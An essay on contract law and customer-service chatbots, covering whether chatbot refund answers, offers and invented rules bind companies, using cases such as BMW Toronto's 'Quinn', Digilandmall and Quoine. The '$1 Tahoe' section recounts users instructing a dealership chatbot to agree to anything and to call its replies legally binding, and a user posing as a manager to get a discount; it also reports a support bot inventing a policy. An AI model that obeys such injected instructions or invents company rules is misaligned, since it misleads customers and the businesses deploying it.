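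A serious promise can still be too vague to enforce, but courts find this only as a last resort. Leggatt quoted an earlier ruling that an agreement fails for uncertainty only if it is "legally or practically impossible" to give it any sensible content. The smoke-ball advert did not specify how long the protection would last. Lord Justice Lindley thought it lasted for a reasonable time after use, while Bowen thought it lasted only as long as the customer kept using the ball. Mrs Carlill fell ill while still using it, so she won on either reading.

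"Cancel a day before departure and we will refund your fare" is easily definite enough for a court to enforce. Without the deadline, the court could still enforce it by allowing a reasonable time. A court could not say what "Don't worry, we'll make this right" was worth, and such loose wording also suggests that nobody meant to be bound. If the customer asks how much and the chatbot names a figure, the two messages together may be definite enough.

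### What a reasonable customer knows about AI

Many people who use chatbots have seen one make something up. A company could argue that a reasonable customer therefore treats every chatbot answer as provisional, however firmly worded. The court in Hangzhou reasoned similarly about the app that promised 100,000 yuan.

Leggatt explained that a court applying the objective test considers the words in their context, including relevant background facts known to both parties. The unreliability of chatbots may now be one of those facts, so a company could argue that a reasonable customer would not take a chatbot's answer as a promise. But courts do not treat a shop assistant's promise as provisional just because everybody knows that human staff make mistakes.

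Whether a customer can reasonably believe a particular answer depends on its subject as well as on the chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 customers ask whether their fares are refundable, and that the chatbot gets 5% of the answers wrong. If half of the fares are refundable, it correctly says "yes" 475 times and wrongly says "yes" 25 times, so a customer who reads "yes" can be 95% sure of it. If only 20 of the fares are refundable, it correctly says "yes" 19 times and wrongly says "yes" 49 times, so most of its "yes" answers are wrong.

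The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases. Although the figures are invented, they show why a general reputation for errors proves little. Customers don't know an airline's true figures, but they have a rough idea of which benefits are common. A reasonable customer can therefore believe a fallible chatbot when it describes an ordinary benefit, but should be more careful when it describes an unusual one.

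Doubts about a chatbot's accuracy also matter more for information than for promises. A person who reads that a museum opens at nine may wonder whether the chatbot is right, but a person who reads "we will refund you" has less to check, because the company can pay whether or not it had planned to. The customer might still doubt that the company stands behind the answer, but that doubt is less reasonable when the company put the chatbot on its website for customers to ask instead of an employee. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* argues that a business cannot replace an employee with a machine and then disown what the machine says in that job.

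Giving the chatbot a human name weakens the company's argument further. A customer who thinks "Sam" is an employee has no reason to allow for a chatbot's errors, and a court applying Blackburn's test would assume that a reasonable person knew no more than the customer did. The customer loses this argument if the chatbot has a label such as "AI assistant". But the label only describes what is answering, and a customer can't infer from it that the company won't stand by the answer. Whether a customer could infer that from an added warning about mistakes is a question about disclaimers.

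Public knowledge that AI makes mistakes should therefore count against a customer who relies on a strange or extravagant promise, but not against one who believes a routine answer about refunds.

### "Quinn" and the BMW

BMW Toronto's chatbot shows how much can depend on a few words. In a case reported in June 2026, Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill for his 2021 BMW X3 and asked the dealership that had sold it to him whether it would buy the car back. A chatbot calling itself "Quinn from BMW Toronto" answered by text. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, the chatbot never identified itself as AI, and Giacomelli thought he was dealing with a person.

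Quinn first asked about the car and confirmed how much Giacomelli owed on his loan. These messages promised nothing.

Quinn then offered $27,162.79, exactly the amount of the loan, which meant "no money owing, and no cash back", according to the text quoted in The Autopian. This was an offer because it gave a price to the cent for a particular car and stated what would happen to the loan. The dealer might say that the price was only an estimate until somebody had inspected the car, but the car was already at the dealership for diagnosis and repair. The trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) also calls it a firm offer.

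The sales manager later said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the dealer's price. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, he added that Quinn was supposed only to relay offers that humans had made. Neither fact changes what the message conveyed to a customer unaware of them. If Giacomelli had replied "I accept", he would have had a strong argument for a contract at $27,162.79.

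Instead he asked for more, $28,000 according to The Autopian and $28,500 according to Jalopnik. This was a counter-offer, which rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one. In the Alberta case *Winslow v Thivierge*, Marion (2026) treated it as well-established law that a "counteroffer kills the original offer". Just asking "Is that your best price?" would have left Quinn's offer open, but the reports that mention his reply describe it as a counter-offer.

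The argument for a contract depends on the message in which Quinn answered that the new figure "sounds reasonable" and proposed to "lock in today at 3:30". *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC News thought it reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had set up a meeting. On that view, Quinn accepted the counter-offer, and the appointment was only for completing the sale. The price would then have been $28,000, $837.21 more than the dealer eventually paid.

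But an acceptance must be unequivocal, as Marion also noted. A person who finds a price reasonable has not yet agreed to pay it, and "lock in today at 3:30" suggests that the parties would not settle the deal until that afternoon. Jalopnik adds that Quinn said "the team" would consider the figure. If so, a reasonable customer would have realised that somebody at the dealership still had to approve it.

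*Winslow* shows why a booked appointment is not enough on its own. A buyer returned the sellers' counter-offer for a rural property with "Saw and Saw Table" added to the goods included in the sale. The sellers never initialled the change. According to the buyer's agent, the sellers' agent nevertheless gave the go-ahead for the deposit, and the buyer left a cheque for $20,000 at her office. Marion found no contract. Sales of land need signed writing, so the buyer's case was harder than Giacomelli's would have been. Still, paying a deposit or booking a meeting is only evidence that the parties think they have a deal, and it cannot replace an acceptance.

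Giacomelli might have tried to fall back on the first offer. In the Canadian case *Livingstone v Evans*, described in the textbook extract *C. The Acceptance*, an owner offered land for $1,800 and the buyer replied, "Send lowest cash price. Will give $1,600 cash." The owner's agent answered, "Cannot reduce price", and the buyer then accepted at $1,800. The court held that the agent's answer had renewed the original offer, according to Case Judgments' *How Livingstone v Evans Defines Counteroffer in Contract Law*. Quinn's reply could also have renewed the first offer, since a dealer that finds $28,000 reasonable will presumably still pay $27,162.79.

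The buyer in *Livingstone*, however, accepted the renewed offer while it was still open. In Toronto, a sales consultant phoned moments after Quinn's last message to say that the offer was not valid and that the dealer would pay $20,000 at most. A party can generally withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it. If Giacomelli had texted back "See you at 3:30" before the call, he could have argued that he had accepted, though it is unclear at which price.

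*Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from Ontario's Used Car Dealers Association (UCDA), also concludes that there was no contract. (OMVIC is the body with which the province's car salespeople must register.) Its main reasons are the counter-offer and the phone call, and on the reported messages its argument is stronger than the opposing lawyer's. The lawyer's view becomes more plausible if Quinn never mentioned "the team", but "lock in" still reads more naturally as a plan to make a deal than as a deal.

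The UCDA adds that there was no signed contract, which Ontario law requires, and that a chatbot is not a registered salesperson. These points are less convincing because such rules exist largely to protect customers, and it would be odd if a dealer could get out of a bargain by relying on its own failure to follow them.

The dealership reinstated the offer of $27,162.79 after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted at once. That exchange created a contract, but by then a human was making the offer. The dealership's decision to pay isn't evidence that it was already bound, since the UCDA says the dealership was trying to undo the bad press.

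### Promises made after the sale

If the customer has already paid for the ticket when the chatbot says it is refundable, the answer cannot have been part of what they bought. The customer has to show that the airline later agreed to change the contract, and English courts have traditionally required fresh consideration for a change.

*Dick Bentley* also illustrates this rule. The dealer had guaranteed the car for 12 months. When some engine parts needed replacing, the dealer asked for £60 and the customer agreed, but the parts turned out to have failed within the guarantee period. Denning said there was no consideration for the customer's promise, because the dealer had offered only to do what he was already bound to do.

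Courts have since relaxed the rule. In *Williams v Roffey*, a builder promised a carpenter extra money to finish work he had already agreed to do, and the Court of Appeal enforced the promise because the builder gained a practical benefit from it. Leggatt thought this decision had effectively made the old rule obsolete, and he knew of no claim based on an agreement that had failed this century for lack of consideration. Ashley's lawyers had already dropped the point, so these remarks do not bind other courts. They also help the passenger less than they seem to, because the builder benefited from work the carpenter still had to do, whereas a passenger who has paid in full has nothing left to perform.

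Sometimes the passenger does give something in return. If the chatbot writes "Cancel today and we'll refund your fare", the passenger gives up a seat that the airline can sell again, just as the family in the WestJet case gave up a replacement flight. In British Columbia the passenger may not need this argument, because the tribunal there did not require fresh consideration.

A customer who gave nothing in return may still rely on promissory estoppel, which stops a party from going back on a promise not to enforce its strict rights once the other side has relied on that promise. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 20, its chatbot tells a customer that they have 60, and the customer waits until day 45. The shop could not fairly insist on the original deadline, because the customer would have met it if the chatbot had given the right answer. But English courts do not generally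 let a claimant use this doctrine to create a new right. It can extend the time for a refund that the contract already allows, but it is unlikely to make a non-refundable $900 ticket refundable.

### Can a chatbot take rights away?

In 2025, Cursor's support bot, "Sam", told existing subscribers by email that each subscription was limited to one device, a rule it had invented. Even if a subscriber had believed the email and stopped using a second computer, the limit would not have become part of the contract. The email presented the limit as an existing rule and did not ask the subscriber to agree to anything, and a customer who stays silent does not ordinarily accept a change. The subscriber also received nothing in return for giving up the second computer, much like the car buyer who agreed to pay for repairs that his guarantee covered.

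Under Blackburn's test, Cursor would also have to show that it believed the subscriber had agreed to the limit, and dealt with the subscriber on that basis, to hold the subscriber to it. Cursor could not have believed this, because it had no such rule and did not know its chatbot had announced one. A customer can still hold a company to a benefit its chatbot invented, because the customer believed in it.

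The same reasoning applies to a new customer who reads about the limit before subscribing. The customer expects to use one computer, but the company thinks it is selling its ordinary subscription, which doesn't have that limit. The company would have no good ground for enforcing the limit later.

The email may even have given some subscribers a right to end their contracts. If a company's words would lead a reasonable person to conclude that it will not perform an essential part of the contract, the other side can end the contract and claim damages. A programmer who works on two machines every day could argue that a one-device rule denied them an essential part of the contract. The company can usually take back such a refusal until the customer acts on it, so subscribers who cancelled before Cursor corrected the statement would have a better claim than those who cancelled afterwards.

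## When does the customer's knowledge of an error release the company?

A customer can usually treat an airline's statement that a fare is refundable as a promise if they believe it, but not if they know that the airline does not mean it. Lawyers call the second situation unilateral mistake, because one party is mistaken about the terms and the other knows it. Hannen described the rule in *Smith v Hughes*, but the standard illustration is a later English case about hare skins.

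### Hare skins by the pound

In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the sellers offered a buyer 30,000 Argentine hare skins. They meant to quote a price per skin but quoted it per pound. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of what the sellers intended. He accepted, and sued when they refused to deliver.

The judge, Singleton, held that there was no contract, because the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer expressed what the sellers really intended. The trade normally priced hare skins by the piece, and the two sides had done so in their earlier discussions.

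A low price alone might have looked like a bargain, but the earlier discussions showed that it was an error. Similarly, if a customer and a chatbot have exchanged several messages about a $900 fare and the chatbot then quotes $90, the customer can see from the conversation that the quote is a mistake.

### Printers for S$66

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) concerned an error on a website. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a company related to the seller was working on a training template when he accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 and replaced its description with the number "55". Nobody at the seller noticed until a customer asked about the price on the morning of 13 January. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The seller's system had automatically recorded the plaintiffs'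 orders as successful, and both sides accepted that this would ordinarily make a contract.

Six friends had ordered 1,606 of the printers, and they sued when the seller refused to deliver. They would have paid about S$106,000 for goods with a list price of about S$6.2 million. On average they had ordered 268 printers each, while the other 778 buyers had ordered about three each.

The friends said they had thought the price was genuine, but their messages contradicted this. The first buyer learned of the offer at 1:17 a.m. from a friend, who guessed in an online chat that somebody had posted the wrong price. The buyer replied that he hoped the seller had not "realised their error already" and that he would buy as many as he could. He later told 54 friends and business contacts by email that he did not know whether the price was an error, adding "No harm trying right?"

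Several of the others had looked up the printer's normal price to work out their profit. One ordered 760 printers for himself and 330 for his brother, and received an email about what companies had done after similar mistakes. Another, a lawyer, said he had thought the model might be obsolete, but the trial judge questioned what use he would have had for 100 obsolete printers.

The courts held that the contracts were void because the buyers were probably aware of the error. They did not have to be certain of it, since even the first buyer had written that he did not know whether the price was wrong.

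One buyer said that finding the same price on another of the seller's websites had reassured him, but the judge did not believe him. A customer who suspects an error and asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" has a similar problem, because whatever caused the first wrong answer may also cause the second. Asking may still help an honest customer who had only a slight doubt.

### Actual knowledge or "ought to have known"?

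The trial judge in *Digilandmall* found that the buyers actually knew of the mistake. He added that the contracts would have been void even if the buyers merely ought to have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the buyers actually knew, but rejected the view that constructive knowledge would have made the contracts void.

In Singapore, a contract is void for unilateral mistake only if the other party actually knew of the error. Actual knowledge includes wilful blindness, and a court may infer it from what a reasonable person would have realised. If the other party ought to have known but didn't, the court may set the contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party acted unconscionably. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake can count as unconscionable conduct.

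Canadian courts are readier to help the mistaken party. In *256593 BC Ltd v 456795 BC Ltd* (1999), the British Columbia Court of Appeal said that a court can set aside a contract in equity when one party "knows or ought to know" of the other's mistake about a fundamental term and takes advantage of it. The mistaken party must also show that enforcing the bargain would be unjust, and has a high burden of proof.

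English law is less settled. A summary of *Hartog v Colin and Shields* applies the rule to a party who "knows or really ought to have known" of the error. *Chitty on Contracts* said in 1999 that it was unclear whether constructive knowledge was enough. In *OT Africa Line v Vickers* (1996), the judge required a "real reason to suppose the existence of a mistake". English courts also seem, on balance, to lack the separate equitable power that Singapore's courts have.

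The difference matters for a customer who is honest but careless. Suppose a chatbot offers a $900 ticket for $9, and any reasonable person would see an error, but this customer takes it for a promotion. In Singapore the customer would probably keep the ticket, since they neither knew of the mistake nor acted unconscionably. In Canada the airline would have a good chance of setting the contract aside.

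The airline should win in England too, because Blackburn's test protects only a reasonable reading of the airline's words. If a reasonable person in the customer's position would have seen that the price was an error, that person would not have thought the airline was agreeing to it. The Singapore court answered that, without actual knowledge of the error, there is no reason to depart from the objective principle. But that assumes the airline objectively appeared to agree, which is the point in dispute.

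A customer who knew of the error cannot enforce the contract, even if the seller was careless. In *Digilandmall* the seller left the wrong price online for five days and still won, and a company that has barely tested its chatbot can rely on the same rule.

The choice between the two remedies can also affect someone who later buys the goods from the customer. If the contract is void, even an innocent buyer gets no rights through it, whereas a court applying equity can protect that buyer. This difference matters more when the contract is for something that can be resold, such as a car, than when the dispute is over a refund.

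### The $1 Tahoe

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian dealership, had a chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that the software company Fullpath supplied it. According to Futurism, a programmer noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" and got the bot to write code. His screenshots spread, and other people began trying to get it to do stranger things.

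One of them, Chris Bakke, told the bot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He also told it to end each reply by saying it was "a legally binding offer", with "no takesies backsies". He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that normally costs more than $50,000. The bot answered that it was a deal and added the sentence he had dictated.

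If Bakke had sued for the car, his claim would have failed because no reasonable person in his position would have thought the dealership was agreeing to sell him a Tahoe for $1, and he can hardly have thought so himself. The low price would not have defeated the claim by itself, because $1 can be enough consideration in English and Canadian law, where courts do not ask whether the price is fair.

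The words "legally binding" do not help Bakke, because he wrote them. Such words normally suggest that a company means to be bound, but here they show only that the bot followed his instruction. Bakke cannot rely on them, just as a shopper who switches the price tag on a coat cannot rely on the new price.

According to Gizmodo, Fullpath's chief executive said people had been trying "for hours" to make the bot misbehave and that it had resisted many attempts. A log showing that a customer tried for hours to get a particular answer is strong evidence that they knew the company would not willingly give it. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealership removed the chatbot.

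Another user's deal with a dealership's chatbot is a harder case because the price was plausible. The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser got the bot to cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add several extras, including a weekend at a luxury resort. A dealer might well give that discount of about 7% on a used car, but Fraser had posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what to offer, so he knew that no manager had approved the deal.

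A customer who got the same discount by asking politely, or by asking four times, would be in a much better position. A company that lets a chatbot negotiate prices has to expect bargaining, and a customer who bargains, unlike one who rewrites the bot's instructions or impersonates a manager, can honestly think that the company allows the bot to offer that price.

Customers may also lie about themselves, for example by claiming that a grandmother has died to get a bereavement fare. The company can then usually set the contract aside for misrepresentation, without having to prove that the customer knew the chatbot was wrong.

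The customer's knowledge can also come from outside the chat. In his dissent in *Quoine v B2C2*, Lord Mance imagined a seller of oats who reads a note on the absent buyer's desk and learns that the buyer thinks the contract is for old oats. The seller cannot then hold the buyer to a contract for new oats, even though neither mentioned the point. If a customer reads online that a fault is making a shop's chatbot give 80% discounts, and hurries to get one, the shop can likewise use that post as evidence that the customer knew of the error.

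### Errors that a customer has no reason to notice

Most wrong answers are much harder to spot than an offer to sell a car for $1. A chatbot might offer new customers 10% off when the company has no such discount, or tell a buyer they have 60 days to return a coat when the real limit is 30. Other shops offer similar terms, so the customer has no reason to suspect an error. When BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a price for a used car, the car's owner found the price believable enough to take seriously.

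A customer can know that chatbots sometimes make mistakes without knowing that a particular answer is wrong. The buyers in *Digilandmall* had a specific reason for suspicion, because the printer normally cost 58 times the advertised price. A customer who has read the shop's 30-day policy also has a specific reason to doubt the chatbot.

Customers do not generally have to investigate an answer that looks normal. The Singapore Court of Appeal pointed out that the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care. The position is different if a customer already suspects an error, especially if they avoid opening the returns policy because they expect to find a 30-day limit, which could count as wilful blindness. Saving a screenshot is much weaker evidence of suspicion, since careful people also keep records of promises they believe.

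The customer's knowledge of the error matters only if the customer had it when the contract was made. If a customer buys the coat at noon and finds the 30-day policy an hour later, the sale still stands.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Courts in these cases can examine what a person knew when they read the offer. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, nobody had read the offer because computer programs on both sides made the contracts.

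Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program placed most of the orders that kept the market active, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Over the next six days, the orders already on the exchange ran out.

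Two traders had borrowed Ether from Quoine. The platform continually checked whether they could afford to repay it, using the prices of orders on the exchange. With so few orders left, it calculated that they might not be able to, so it automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy Ether at the best available price.

B2C2, another trader, used software written by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. On 19 April the fallback took effect, and the platform matched B2C2's offers with the two traders' forced purchases.

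In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth about 12.4 Bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.5 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the two traders had been mistaken about the price.

### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on this point. They held, first, that the traders had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, because the programs had bought and sold at the prices their rules produced. The traders' mistake was to assume the exchange would work properly, much as Hughes had assumed the oats were old.

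The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if there had been a relevant mistake. Its software was deterministic and could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had set it to do, so the judges looked at his knowledge. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that nobody would trade at the fallback price except by mistake, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake.

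The relevant period ran from when Boonen wrote the program until the programs made the contract. The knowledge of whoever was running the software during that time could also count. If Boonen had discovered the fault on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, that would have counted against B2C2.

But the trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought anybody was unlikely to trade at that price, and he did not know about the fault. B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

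Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court who had also been the judge in *OT Africa*, dissented. He agreed that the traders had not been mistaken about a term, but would have set the trades aside in equity. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed the trades to anything but a fundamental error, and B2C2's own email showed that none could. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept whatever the computers do in a breakdown.

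The majority thought this test artificial because it had the court imagine a human check that the parties had chosen to trade without. Mance thought it more artificial to ignore the state of the market when the trades took place.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik (2019), in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, had already criticised the trial judge for asking what the programmer knew. They argued that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that someone else has yet to make. They also imagined *Digilandmall* with the roles reversed, so that a human made the mistake and the party using software benefited. The human could then almost never prove that the other side knew about it.

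The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, and that knowledge gained later also counts. This is a good answer for software designed to find pricing errors. If somebody writes a program that buys any printer listed at less than 5% of its usual price, a court could find that they expected sellers to make mistakes and meant to exploit them. But Low and Mik are still right that somebody who writes an ordinary shopping program, without thinking about pricing errors, could keep a S$66 printer that a human buyer would have to give up.

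### Language models on either side

In the usual chatbot case, the company's program makes the error and a human customer reads it. Because the company is the mistaken party, the court needs to ask only what the customer knew, not what the programmer knew. This holds even when the program is a language model whose answer nobody foresaw.

A customer who did know of the error might try to use the other part of the majority's reasoning. They would argue that the company only assumed its chatbot would work properly, as the traders assumed the exchange would, and so was not mistaken about a term.

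*Digilandmall* is a better comparison than *Quoine*. The printer seller had a price in mind but its website showed a different one, just as an airline has a refund policy but its chatbot may state another. The traders in *Quoine* had no particular price in mind, because the platform bought for them at whatever price was available.

The programmer's knowledge matters when the customer makes the mistake and the company's chatbot accepts it. Suppose a customer selling a car to a dealer means to ask for $28,000 but types $2,800, and the chatbot agrees. A human salesperson would have noticed at once. Relying on *Quoine*, the dealer could argue that no employee read the message and no programmer had such an error in mind. If that argument succeeded, the dealer would be better off for having replaced its salesperson with a program.

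Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, argue that the majority's rule is harder to apply to systems that can give different outputs for the same input. The link between what a programmer intended and what such a system does is much weaker. With a language model, it is also unclear who the programmer is. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about this dealer or its cars, and the employee who wrote the dealer's instructions may not have thought about typing errors.

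The same difficulty arises when a customer uses an AI agent to bargain. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state counts when the party that made no mistake contracts through a non-deterministic AI system, with no human involved at the time. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Toronto and goes to bed. The airline's chatbot mistakenly offers a $900 seat for $9, and the agent buys it.

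On the majority's approach, the customer would probably keep the seat, because neither they nor any programmer knew of the error. The answer would change if the customer had told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the airline corrected them. This instruction would be direct evidence of the customer's intention, so a court would not need to examine a programmer's state of mind.

Cheong and Zou describe several other approaches. Harsimar Dhanoa would look at the contracting party's own knowledge, as courts do when somebody acts through a lawyer. This would fit AI agents better than searching for the programmer, but it would not help the airline if the customer was asleep. Vincent Ooi would put the risk of a software failure on the party that deployed the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Cheong and Zou themselves suggest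 relying more on statutes against unconscionable conduct. An Australian statute, for example, lets a court examine a "system of conduct", which might cover a company whose software routinely exploits its customers' errors.

Mance's test is simpler to apply. The court would ask whether a reasonable person who saw the $9 offer, and knew the circumstances, would have recognised a fundamental error. If so, the customer could not keep the seat, even though an agent had bought it. The same test would protect the car seller who typed $2,800. Neither English nor Canadian courts have to follow *Quoine*, and Canadian courts could reach Mance's result quite easily, since they already accept that it can be enough that the other party ought to have known of the error.

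Unlike Boonen's software, some AI agents also write notes as they work, and a log might contain the sentence "This fare is probably a mistake, so book it now." No court appears to have decided whether that counts as the customer's knowledge. It probably should, at least if the customer could read the log before the agent paid, because a customer who relies on the agent's acceptance has a weak argument for disowning the notes that led to it.

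## Can disclaimers and written terms take the promise back?

A company that knows its chatbot makes mistakes can post a notice in the chat window or add a protective clause to its terms. People call both of these disclaimers, but they work in different ways.

| Device | Invented example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warning | "Our assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information." | The customer does not take the answer as a promise |
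| Authority notice | "This assistant cannot approve refunds or change our terms." | The chatbot has no apparent authority to bind the company |
| Entire-agreement clause | "These terms are the whole agreement between us." | A promise made before the sale has no contractual force |
| Written-changes clause | "Changes to these terms must be in writing and signed by both of us." | A promise made after the sale does not change the contract |

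None of these openly excludes liability for a promise the company has already made. Courts may still treat them as exclusions if that is their real effect, and exclusions have to pass stricter tests.

### Warnings that answers may be wrong

Sellers of land used such warnings long before chatbots existed. Estates Gazette's *Cremdean Properties Ltd and another v Nash and others* reports a dispute over a block of properties in Bristol, which the buyers agreed to purchase in 1973 for £552,500. The sale document mentioned planning consent for about 17,900 square feet of offices, but the buyers said there was room for only 14,700. According to a footnote, the sellers believed the particulars to be correct but did not guarantee them, and buyers had to check every statement themselves.

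The sellers argued that the footnote meant they had made no representation at all, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Scarman said that a warning to check a statement is consistent with somebody having made it. But Lord Justice Bridge read the words about accuracy as an attempt to exclude *contractual* liability. He also thought the instruction to check might matter at trial, when the buyers would have to prove that they had relied on the figure.

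Wording like this therefore helps a company more against a claim in contract than against one for misrepresentation. If an airline's chat window displays "We do not guarantee these answers", a customer who reads it knows that the airline is not promising accurate answers. "Our assistant can make mistakes" is weaker, because it warns that an answer may be wrong without saying who bears the loss if it is.

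Either warning works only if the customer has a fair chance to see it before they buy. It doesn't have to be a term of the contract, because it works by affecting how a reasonable person reads the chatbot's answer. A line directly above the text box is visible enough, but one behind a menu icon probably isn't.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered chatbot warnings in its 2026 legal statement on harm caused by AI. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A provider that clearly labels the output as AI-generated, and says it has not reviewed it, may be less likely to count as the maker of the chatbot's statements. The taskforce was writing about tort liability, and its legal statement does not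 bind any court.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the taskforce thought a court would probably attribute statements by a business's website chatbot to the business. Somebody who merely passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about the subject, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A help desk on an airline's website, with the airline's name at the top and an AI label underneath, can fit both descriptions. But an airline can hardly claim to know nothing about its own refund rules, so the label alone should not protect it.

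### Inviting questions while warning against the answers

Companies want customers to use a chatbot because each conversation may save a phone call. If customers took the warning to mean that they could not rely on any answer, they would have to phone anyway. A reasonable customer who sees both the invitation to use the chatbot and the warning will try to interpret them consistently, perhaps as meaning that the chatbot is usually right but that customers should check anything expensive or surprising.

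How much the warning helps the company depends on how easily the customer can check the chatbot's answer. A customer who spends $900 without checking has a weaker case if a link beside the answer opens a short page with the rule for that fare. If the link opens forty pages of conditions, a court should give the warning less weight, since the customer probably turned to the chatbot because they could not work out which condition applied.

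In *Moffatt*, Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A clear warning would give them a reason, so a company that displays such a warning can distinguish the case.

But a company gets much better protection by correcting the error before the sale. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a fare is refundable, but the payment page then shows "Non-refundable: no money back if you cancel" beside the "buy" button. A reasonable customer who reads this notice can no longer be confident that the airline is promising a refund, and should at least ask which statement is right.

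### Notices that the chatbot cannot make commitments

A company can also tell customers that its chatbot has no authority to bind it. The main English authority is *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, a 1974 decision about a property auction, which isurv summarises. The catalogue stated that the auctioneers had no authority to "make or give any representation or warranty" about the property. The buyers had the catalogue when they phoned the auctioneers, and they said the auctioneers misinformed them about the council's slum clearance plans. Mr Justice Brightman held that the buyers had to complete the purchase, because a principal may publicise the limits of an agent's authority.

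The buyers also relied on section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which let a party exclude liability for misrepresentation only if the exclusion was fair and reasonable. Brightman held that the section did not apply because it covered only statements by a party or an authorised agent, and the auctioneers had no authority to make this one.

A term denying an agent's authority can protect the principal even when the principal supplied the wrong information. In Estates Gazette's *Collins v Howell-Jones and another*, a man agreed to buy a run-down house for £2,500 after the sellers' estate agents gave him plans that wrongly showed a demolished part of it as having had two storeys. The sellers had given the agents those plans, but still won in the Court of Appeal because the agents had made the misrepresentation and the sales particulars denied the agents authority to make any.

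An airline would like to use the same rule for its chatbot, but the rule applies only when the speaker and the liable party are different people. In *Cremdean*, Bridge agreed with Brightman's reasoning but said that a seller cannot use a clause to avoid section 3 for a statement he has undoubtedly made himself. If courts treat a chatbot as the company's instrument, as they probably will in England and Canada, the company is in the same position as that seller.

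Even then, an authority notice can help the company under the objective test. A customer who reads "This assistant cannot approve refunds" and then persuades the chatbot to approve one has little reason to think the airline has agreed.

The notice is much less useful when the chatbot only describes the airline's rules. A customer who asks "Is this fare refundable?" wants to know the existing rule, and a clerk with no power to change the rules can still be expected to know them. To cover this answer, the airline would have to follow the auction catalogue and deny the chatbot authority to make any statement about its fares. That limit was plausible for auctioneers because their main job was to sell the property, but customers would find it hard to believe that an airline had not authorised a support chatbot to answer questions.

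Even sellers at auction cannot always rely on conditions that deny the auctioneer authority to make representations. Estates Gazette reports another case in which the sellers relied on such conditions, but the court held that the auctioneer had apparent authority for what he said from the rostrum, and the buyers recovered their deposit. A company's official help page resembles the rostrum because the public expects to hear from the company there.

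### Terms that the customer has not read

A clause in a company's written terms can limit a promise only if it has become part of the contract. The English rules come from *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), in which a railway lost a bag from a station cloakroom and relied on a condition on the back of the ticket. A customer who knows that a document contains conditions accepts them by going ahead with the contract, even without reading them. If the customer does not know, the conditions apply only if the company did what was reasonably sufficient to give notice of them.

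A company must do more to draw attention to a harsh term. In *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1987), an advertising agency returned hired photographic transparencies late, and the library demanded an exorbitant fee under a condition on its delivery note. The court awarded the library only a reasonable sum because it had not fairly drawn the condition to the agency's attention.

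In *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal applied these rules to a website. Parker-Grennan paid £5 to play an online lottery game. The screen showed that she had won £10, but because of a software error in the animation, it also showed a second pair of matching numbers, which carried a prize of £1 million. Under the game's rules, winning numbers turned white and flashed, and the second pair did neither.

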